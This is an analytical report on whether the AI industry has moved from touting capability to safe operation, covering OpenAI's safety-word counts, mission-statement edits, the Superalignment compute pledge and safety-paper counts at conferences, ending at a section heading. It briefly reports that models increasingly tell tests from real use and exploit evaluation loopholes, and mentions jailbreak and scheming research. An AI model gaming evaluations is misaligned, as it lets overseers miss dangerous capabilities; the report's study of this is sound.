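# Capability and Safe Operation in the AI Industry's Stated Priorities

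## What would count as a shift from capability to safe operation

AI companies advertise both what their systems can do and how safely people can use them. In September 2026, as the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that development should slow down, Nick Reese suggested that the balance between the two might change. Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, teaches at New York University. Speaking to the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he asked what would happen if people judged AI the way they judge airlines: "On time and haven't had a crash in who knows how long." He added that people do not tolerate airliner crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures.

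Reese did not state the other half of the comparison, that AI companies mostly earn their reputations through new abilities, such as scoring higher on a test or solving a harder problem. Reese was also asking what could happen, so the remark is not evidence that anyone's standards have changed.

The airline standard works partly because someone tracks and publishes airlines' performance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) gives passengers figures on flight delays, mishandled baggage and oversold flights, and a federal statistics bureau collects the delay data. Much of the equivalent information is missing for AI products. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI products that act on a user's behalf, found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and it found no third-party testing for 23. Capability test scores were also scarce,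 available for only nine products.

Reliability is also different from safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines reliability as consistently doing the intended job and safety as being unlikely to cause harm. A coding assistant that freezes twice a day but hurts nobody is unreliable and safe. So a company that advertises a dependable product is promising reliability, which is closer to capability than to safety unless a failure would harm someone.

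### Capability, deployment safety and safe operation

Capability means what an AI system can do and how well. The usual evidence is a test score. In June 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, a test of demanding coding tasks, compared with 13.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT 5.5. These scores measure how often each model writes acceptable code, but not what else it might do once it has access to a customer's computers.

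Deployment safety covers the measures that keep a system from causing harm once people or companies use it, beginning with the decision whether to release it. The industry uses the term itself. OpenAI, for example, has a *Deployment safety* site where it publishes the risks it measures and how its released models perform in tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with conditions. It wrote at the launch that people could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage, so it set up the product to answer queries on some topics with the weaker Opus 4.8.

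Safe operation is the day-to-day part of deployment safety: limits on what a running system may do, monitoring, and repair after failures. A bank that uses a coding agent on its software might let the agent read code and propose changes but bar it from customer records. The bank might also require a person's approval before any change reaches the live payment system, log every command, and keep a way to reverse a bad change. Scores on capability tests don't show whether an agent operates safely. An agent could deliver perfect code after copying customer data to the wrong place, and anyone who graded only the finished code would miss it. An agent that refuses half its tasks will score badly without being any more careful with the data it does handle.

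A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, like the one at the bank. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

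The system card for ChatGPT agent shows how such a trigger works. OpenAI had set a "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold, but took a precautionary approach anyway. Frameworks can also cover models that are not on sale. The risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include severe harm from developing or storing a model, as well as from using it.

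### Three kinds of work under one word

Safety work before release means testing a model, training it to refuse dangerous requests and writing up the results. Some of that testing has become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI wrote in the ChatGPT agent card that its recent models pass its standard test for disallowed content almost perfectly, and that the test no longer detects small changes.

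Safety in use needs different evidence, namely records of what running systems did, including incidents, blocked actions and repair times. Frequent testing does not supply these records. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub to share results on an ongoing basis, whereas system cards give them at launch. That is an improvement, but the hub still reports test results rather than events in customers' systems. The results cover things like how often a model makes up facts and how easily someone can get round its rules.

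An older concern is that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collects some blunt statements of this concern from 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone who holds that view may reasonably regard a coding agent's permissions as a side issue, and the bank's engineers may just as reasonably regard extinction as outside their job. The work does overlap, since a company that cannot monitor a coding agent seems unlikely to contain a more powerful system. But one of these concerns can gain money and staff while another loses them.

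A hypothetical company shows how the total can hide this. It has ten people working on extinction risk, ten on testing before release and ten on monitoring systems after release. A year later the numbers are two, ten and thirty. The company can truthfully say that its safety staff grew by 40%, from 30 to 42, and a critic can reply, also truthfully, that it cut the staff working on the worst outcome by 80%. Neither mentions that the monitoring team tripled, which is the change that matters for safe operation.

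What the label covers also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, while the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Researchers who count safety papers also have to choose what to include. Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed ordinary reliability separately. Of the papers that met this definition, 0.8% drew on deployed systems. A real surge in papers that meet it could therefore have almost nothing to do with safe operation.

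### Statements, allocation and costly commitments

Statements, such as blog posts, speeches and pages of principles, are the weakest grade of evidence. They are easy to collect and show framing, meaning what a speaker puts first and treats as the measure of success, but anyone can make them. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their environmental record, sets out the economics, which go back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. An investor cannot see directly which firm is clean. A signal helps only if sending it costs a dirty firm enough more than a clean one that the dirty firm will not imitate it. Retrofitting a factory passes that test, but a net-zero pledge fails because any firm can publish one. Economists call such free communication cheap talk, and a page of AI safety principles falls into the same category.

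*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reviews work on what critics call ethics-washing, in which a company treats ethics as a way to improve its reputation but bases its real decisions on product plans and release dates. Safety-washing is the same practice applied to safety.

Statements can at least be specific enough for someone to check. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on whether they kept them. Twelve got credit for advancing AI safety research, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations.

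How a company allocates its engineers and computing power is better evidence, because both are scarce and whatever goes to monitoring cannot also go to training the next model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls signals "natural" when organisations produce them in the ordinary course of business, as distinct from commitments that outsiders extract. Hiring patterns are natural signals in this sense. But outsiders rarely see the whole budget, and a manager can make a team count as safety staff by renaming it.

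The strongest grade of evidence is a costly commitment, a safety decision that gives up revenue, time or competitive position. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would embarrass it if broken. It can sink money at the start, for example into facilities for testing models. It can take on instalment costs, such as verification that it must keep paying for. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may later recover, as with research into models whose workings people can interpret. Reducible costs are weaker evidence of a change in priorities, because a company might make the same investment for profit.

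Because CSET includes public promises, statements and costly commitments overlap. "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards" constrains a company in a way that "We take safety seriously" does not, provided that outsiders can tell when the company breaks the promise and will penalize it for doing so. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised roughly this worry with Huamani and Chan about plans to put independent assessors inside AI companies. Until the companies settle and publish the terms, Tabassi said, such access would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

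Capability scores can show some of what a company gives up for safety. In the results that The Decoder reproduced, Claude Fable 5 scored slightly below its sibling Mythos 5 on some tests because Fable's safeguards had handed those questions to a weaker model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the general point in September 2026, writing that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use). The sacrifice is the slower progress that he said would follow, not the statement itself.

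A delayed release needs careful interpretation as evidence of a shift. Holding back a model costs the company a great deal in lost sales if customers would have bought it next week, but nothing if it does not work yet, and the two announcements can look identical from outside.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose a company publishes 100,000 words in one year and uses the word "safety" 200 times. The next year it publishes 400,000 words and uses it 400 times. The number of mentions has doubled, but the rate has fallen by half, from two per thousand words to one.

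The denominator is the total that the count could have grown along with: the length of the text for words, total headcount for staff, and the number of accepted papers for conference papers. The number of safety papers in Silva's sample grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share of all papers rose about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. That is still a large rise, but in other cases the correction could eliminate the trend or reverse it.

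Word counts also need to be adjusted for the length of time they cover. Wilfley and colleagues tabulated raw yearly counts of "safe" and related words in OpenAI's web articles, and the 2025 count is less than half the 2024 count. Their collection ended in July 2025, so much of the apparent drop comes from comparing a partial year with a full one.

Measuring safety words as a share of all words can still mislead. If a company starts posting long technical manuals, that share may fall even though nobody there cares less about safety. It helps to track capability words in the same text as well, and to look at which of the two comes first.

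### Findings for and against a shift

A shift from capability to safe operation means that companies emphasize safe operation more and capability less. If they talk more about safety but just as much about capability, they have broadened their emphasis, which doesn't count as a shift.

Three findings would support the claim that the industry has shifted its priorities from capability to safe operation. First, company texts and launch announcements would give a larger share of their space to limits, monitoring and repair, and a smaller share to benchmark scores. Second, companies would assign a larger share of their staff and computing power to that work. Third, companies would hold back models that were ready to sell and accept outside checks they could not veto, and they would keep doing both when a rival did neither. The third finding would be the strongest evidence, and a few clear cases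 of it would count for more than many speeches.

Evidence against a shift to safe operation would include safety counts that grew no faster than counts for other topics, or growth confined to extinction or pre-release tests. Safety teams losing staff or computing power while companies made more statements about safety would be stronger evidence against it, and a company dropping a promise once keeping it became expensive would be the strongest. If statements and conduct conflict, conduct should decide. If all the costly decisions come from one or two companies, they would support a conclusion about those companies but not about the industry.

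## OpenAI's words and its safety teams, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI wrote about safety on its website more in 2024 than in any earlier year. In May 2024 it broke up a team it had created ten months earlier to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. So the company's words and its use of staff seem to have moved in opposite directions.

### Ten years of word counts

The word counts come from Wilfley and colleagues, information scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They gathered 424 articles that OpenAI published in the News and Research sections of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They sorted the vocabulary of ethics and safety into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" all counted as one, and totalled the mentions of each concept by year. These are five of the nine terms they tabulated, from 2018 on:

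| Year | "Safe" and variants | "Risk" | "Policy" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 83 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 27 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 20 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 92 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 122 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 57 | 18 | 3 |

Between 2022 and 2024, use of the safety words rose almost elevenfold and use of "risk" almost ninefold. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. Only 16 of the 424 articles used any form of the word. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it.

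The study also covers 30 research publications: 25 preprints and 5 documents from OpenAI's site. The researchers chose these from a pool of 180 because they used some form of the word "ethic", so they don't show how often OpenAI's scientists write about safety. Across the whole pool, mentions of safety and risk spiked in 2019 and 2023. The 2024 peak comes from the website, which OpenAI writes for a broader audience.

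### How well the rise holds up

The 2025 figures cover only part of the year. If the collection ran to the end of July, OpenAI was on course for about 552 mentions of safety and 341 of risk over the full year, both below 2024. If it stopped on July 1, the estimates would be 644 and 398, with safety slightly below its 2024 level and risk slightly above. Both estimates assume OpenAI publishes at an even pace. I think its use of safety words declined mildly, if at all.

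By contrast, OpenAI labelled 10 News articles "Safety" in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025. But the labels can change. Wilfley and colleagues found that a 2023 article, "Planning for AGI and beyond", was first labelled "Safety & Alignment" and later only "Safety".

A bigger problem is that the researchers do not report how many articles OpenAI published each year or how long they were. OpenAI presumably published more on every subject after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. As a rough check, mentions of "policy" rose sixfold between 2022 and 2024, so much of the rise in safety words may simply reflect extra text. But mentions of "alignment", which means getting AI systems to follow human intentions, fell from 57 to 40, so extra text did not raise every count. Safety words made up 33% of all mentions of the nine tabulated terms in 2022, 51% in 2024 and 48% in the part of 2025 covered. These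 shares do not depend on how much OpenAI published, and they suggest that safety words became more common relative to the other terms and lost little of that gain in 2025.

The counts don't show whether attention to safety grew relative to capability, because none of the nine terms is a capability word. A product announcement with nine paragraphs on performance and one on safety adds to the safety count, and enough of those announcements would produce a rise like the one in the table. Ruling that out would require counting words like "benchmark" and "performance" in the same 424 articles.

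### What OpenAI meant by safety

Some of the numbers reflect changes in meaning. "Policy" had 143 mentions in 2017, when OpenAI mostly used it as a technical term. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. The word later came to refer more to usage rules and government. The bump in safety words in 2019 also comes partly from a product name, Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing such systems.

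Wilfley and colleagues tracked the phrases in which OpenAI used the word "safety". Between 2016 and 2018 the company used it rarely, in phrases like "concrete safety problem". From 2020 to 2022 the phrases included "safety bounty" and "safety incident". In 2023 and 2024 they included "safety risk" and the name of the company's Safety and Security Committee, and by mid-2025 "safety check" and "safety testing". The researchers conclude that the word had come to signal compliance, governance and evaluation. Much of that sounds like work done before release. "Safety incident" is closer to safe operation, but we can't tell from a phrase count whether OpenAI was disclosing incidents or promising to watch for them.

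The researchers also accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing. They argue that the company absorbed ethics into "safety" and "alignment", which helped it win over engineers, investors and partners but pushed social and justice-related concerns aside. They add that the choice of words affects whose expertise counts, since emphasising safety favours technical and compliance staff.

The counts support the first part of this well, as OpenAI plainly prefers "safety" to "ethics". The accusation is weaker, because OpenAI hardly talked about ethics. A charge of safety-washing would fit the counts better, but it would need evidence about conduct. Wilfley and colleagues leave it to future research to compare OpenAI's statements with its technical practice.

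### When "safely" left the mission statement

OpenAI removed safety words from the mission statement in its tax returns while adding them to its website. The nonprofit at the top of the company states its mission in a yearly return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), extracts the statements for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to help the world "build safe AI technology". In 2021 its goal was to develop and deploy safe AI itself. The word "safely" first appeared in the return for 2022.

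OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement between its tax returns for 2023 and 2024. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, dated November 13, 2024, the mission was still to build AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, dated November 17, 2025, the whole statement was a single sentence about ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

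Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had been in every previous filing, but it had been in only two. All the earlier returns did mention safe AI in some form, however, so deleting the word ended a reference to safety that had been in every one of them. The filing that dropped the word still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its description of the nonprofit's achievements in 2024.

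OpenAI had explained the shorter wording almost a year before using it on its 2024 tax return. In a December 2024 post about its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had rephrased its mission around 2019, when it created a for-profit arm to raise money. The new mission was the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity that later appeared on the return, and the company planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It added that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It remains unclear why OpenAI kept a longer version on its tax returns, added "safely" to it for 2022 and then dropped it, or why it left the part about building safe AGI off the form.

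Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University management professor who drew attention to the change, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The wording alone is weak evidence for that, since OpenAI could easily have kept "safely" and behaved the same way. Ebrahim argues more persuasively, in a passage Gioino quotes, that outsiders will find it harder to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither the nonprofit nor the company mentions it in its mission. Willison makes the related point that the tax authority can use the mission statement to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its purpose.

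### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company admitted that it had no way to steer or control such a system, and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

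Their plan was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. The team would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work.

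If the company had kept the promise visibly, it would have been strong evidence of its priorities.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike also said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

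Four days later, Kahn (2024) gave a fuller account of the computing power in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. The sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and the staff revolted. One said the problem had existed from the start.

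The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources had a reason to stay anonymous, because employees who left had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticized it. Altman said that the company had never done so and was changing the paperwork. William Saunders (2024), a former employee, later gave a similar account in public, telling the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

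### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike within days. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. As Kahn describes it, their approach emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe.

In July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Their wording was looser than the original pledge, since it left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence with AI safety in general. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted the broader purpose and replied that the company would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple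 years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). However, as in the original pledge, the 20% applied only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured when it made the pledge. Altman then wrote that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman's version. Its opening lines tie the computing power to the new team, but a later passage dedicates it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and adds that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Neither passage dedicates it to safety in general, and OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came on top of its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. Altman's version counts those existing efforts toward the 20%, so OpenAI could keep the promise without doing any research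 on superintelligence.

The amount is also unclear. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its computing power grew tenfold by 2027, that fifth would be 2% of the new total. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the share, or whether OpenAI could leave most of it to the fourth year. Read literally, the promise is not due until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep it, but too late to help the team, which it disbanded in 2024.

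### What replaced the team

OpenAI disbanded the team in the year its use of safety words peaked. The timing suggests but does not prove that OpenAI was using talk to cover for the loss, and some of the talk had other causes. For example, OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in the same month it disbanded the team, and each mention of the committee's name on the website added to the count.

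The "alignment" column better matches what the team did. OpenAI used that word most in 2022, before the team existed, and less in every later year the study covers, including 2024. The numbers are small, and a few long articles could account for them, but they fit with what Altman and Brockman wrote about testing and with the later phrases about safety checks. OpenAI seems to have shifted its safety work away from controlling future superintelligence and toward evaluating the models it was about to sell.

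More safety staff left that autumn. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, departed in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the AGI Readiness team into other groups. Lilian Weng, a safety lead, left in November. These departures don't show whether OpenAI had fewer people working on safety overall, because a company can lose well-known researchers and still increase its safety staff. OpenAI's tax returns can't be used to check, because they cover the nonprofit, which reported one employee for 2024.

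OpenAI's safety committee is the best evidence in the company's favor. At first Altman was one of the board members who ran it, which led to complaints that the company was policing itself. In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman and gave the committee the authority to delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Before that, the committee could only make recommendations. The company loses nothing from this change until the committee delays a product that is ready to sell, so OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a better test of the change than its 2024 announcements.

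## Safety papers at AI research conferences

Research conferences publish every paper they accept, so yearly totals are available, unlike for OpenAI's website. These totals make it possible to calculate the share of papers about safety.

Silva and Oduro counted the safety papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing, and three specialize in ethics and society. In 2020 the ten accepted 6,946 papers, of which 34 (0.5%) were about safety. In 2025 they accepted 20,160, of which 1,282 (6.4%) were about safety. Most of the growth came after 2023, with safety papers rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

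Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but by only 69. The gap was much wider at the seven conferences without an ethics focus, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Still, only about 6% of all papers accepted in 2025 were mainly about safety.

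The series stops there. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out, because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. They told it to keep doubtful papers because a second pass could remove wrongly kept papers but not recover lost ones. The first pass kept 3,172 safety papers. In the second, a variant of the same model checked whether safety was a main goal of each paper or a side note, and confirmed 2,182.

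To check the labels, the researchers had a different model, Gemma 4, repeat both steps on samples of a few hundred papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal, but much of that could be chance, because most papers pass this step. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. A measure better suited to lopsided data gave 0.79. One author then reviewed the disagreements on this step and sided with the original model in 29 of 34. That is somewhat reassuring, but the author was not an independent judge, and nobody looked for papers that both models got wrong.

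The second pass greatly affects the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-pass share in every year. The first-pass share must therefore have risen from 2% or slightly more in 2020 to about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase, compared with a thirteenfold increase for the confirmed papers. Safety's share rose by about six percentage points with or without the second pass, so that figure is more robust than the growth rate.

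### How the definition changes the answer

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from AI companies' frontier safety frameworks and the field's research agendas to see what it leaves out. Their main complaint is that this definition omits harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race. They acknowledge that their rules put most research on racial bias in the ethics class by design, so they checked the papers' vocabulary separately. Of the 254 papers about race in either class, three described the harm in safety terms.

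One of their sorting rules probably inflates the growth in safety papers. It counts an attack on a large language model as safety research, but an attack on a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research. Many researchers moved to language models during these years. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) estimates that papers on generative AI rose from about 15% of the total at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Some of the new safety papers may therefore come from people doing much the same work on a new target. This effect is limited because papers on attacks and robustness make up only a quarter of the safety class.

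Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety much more broadly, including robustness and explanation. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones at twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own sample and compared the labels. They had also labelled 81% of the matched ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the matched safety papers as safety. They had put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

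Broader definitions also show slower growth. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for words such as "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", and counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of the total) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%). They did not check the matches by hand, and words like "risk" also have technical meanings unrelated to safety.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the main evidence against a surge in safety papers. It counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety, at six conferences. The number rose from 489 in 2020 to 1,521 in 2025, but these papers' share at the four general conferences was about 8%, which the report describes as flat since 2019. Papers on security and safety grew by 23% between 2024 and 2025, to 641. By Silva and Oduro's totals, the number of papers at the six conferences grew by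 about 36% that year, so the share on security and safety fell slightly. Silva and Oduro, however, report that safety papers more than doubled over the same period.

The counts conflict partly because their categories differ. Stanford HAI counts transparency and explanation separately from safety, while a third of Silva and Oduro's safety papers are about understanding how models work. Stanford HAI's keywords may also miss newer vocabulary. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. Research on the safety of frontier models has probably grown very fast from almost nothing, while the wider field has grown only modestly faster than AI research as a whole, if at all.

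### From understanding models to attacking them

The mix of safety research changed as it grew. In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about interpretability, which means working out how a model represents information and reaches its answers. By 2025 that had fallen to 33%. Three other groups rose together from 18% to 60%:

- Robustness and defence, which is mostly red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses.
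- Capability control, which in practice consists entirely of papers on training models to behave as intended.
- Threat modelling, which includes safeguards and tests for harmful output.

The 2020 percentages are based on 34 papers, so a single paper changes them by about three percentage points. From 2020 to 2025, interpretability grew from about 19 papers to more than 400, but its share fell because the other three groups together grew faster, from about 6 to about 770. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, barely grew, from about 6 papers to 8.

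Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) are a real problem for anyone running a chatbot, but the methods used to study them suggest that this research is not a move toward safe operation. Of all the safety papers, 94% rely on automated metrics. In a typical jailbreak paper, researchers run a set of attacks against a model and use software to count how many succeed. That measures how vulnerable the model is, but not how often customers try such attacks or whether anyone notices when they work.

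Only 0.8% of safety papers, about 17 in six years, drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Just 0.4% of safety papers audited a system. The model read only abstracts, so it will have missed some papers that mention such evidence later in the text, but probably not enough to change the overall result. Monitoring was the main topic of 18 papers.

Papers on catastrophic risk were only slightly more common than papers on daily operation. Silva and Oduro found 28, or 1.3%, on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Nearly all the growth was in papers on studying, training and attacking models in the laboratory, so both extinction and daily operation remain minor topics.

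### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) separates company research from university research, which Silva and Oduro do not do. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these papers as safety and reliability research. Such research made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

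The companies' safety and reliability research is also more influential, as measured by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems in use has waned. The first claim is well supported, since research in both areas accelerated. They also had two language models estimate how much of the testing research dealt substantively with systems in use, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. The decline in attention to problems in use is less clear. The evidence for it is mainly about bias research, which they say only universities now pursue. Company research on risks after release was a small category throughout, so it had little room to fall.

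That category also understates the work, because each paper could go in only one, and several well-known papers on flattery by chatbots ended up under alignment. To get round this, the researchers searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to eight areas where failures in use could be costly:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
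| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although Character.ai already faced lawsuits over both.

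The search terms were crude. The medicine terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only patients would not count. But a paper about using a model to read financial reports would count under finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were safety research. The numbers are good enough to show that companies publish little on these subjects, but not to rank the subjects.

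Accuracy is the exception. The companies published nearly as many papers on it as the universities did, even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so accuracy made up roughly twice as large a share of the companies' papers. A company would do this work for commercial reasons anyway, because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up and fixing the problem improves the product.

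### The case for opening the logs

Strauss and colleagues blame much of the gap on unequal access to data. A company that runs a model can see what users ask, how the model answers, which safeguards trigger and what goes wrong. Outsiders have only news reports of incidents, a few old collections of chats and what they can learn by testing the public product. The companies have good reason to withhold their data, because logs that reveal bias or manipulation could become evidence in court.

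One paper proposes a reporting system modelled on the one for financial trades. For high-risk uses, companies would provide privacy-protected records of events, traces of what the AI system did at each step, and a description of the model version involved. Researchers could then link a failure to a particular model version. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies and researchers would get some protection from lawsuits. US law already treats banks similarly, requiring them to report suspicious transactions and shielding them from liability when they do so in good faith.

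The diagnosis is convincing, but the claim that sharing would involve "minimal overhead" is not. The researchers point out that common formats for these records exist. But the logs of a coding agent at a bank would contain the bank's code and perhaps its customers' details, so both the bank and the AI company would have to agree to share them. Removing everything sensitive could also remove what a researcher needs to understand the failure. It might be easier to start with counts of incidents and blocked actions, which reveal much less about any one customer.

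### Harms that build up over time

Some problems would be hard to find even with a perfect test before release. Chalkidis and Søgaard are concerned with two such problems, chatbot addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let AI do the work. They cite a study in which doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies performed worse without it. They admit that much of the other evidence is weaker, as it often relies on self-reports.

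The researchers searched technical reports, system cards and similar documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Developers had covered discrimination and hate speech from the start, and violent, sexual or illegal content from early on. Cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Effects on users' minds and skills received very little. The researchers counted any discussion, test or stated intention as coverage, so developers may have done little even about the well-covered harms.

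AI research conferences also had few papers on cognitive or mental health, with ten among roughly 18,000 in 2025. The researchers found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

### Why research on deployed systems lags

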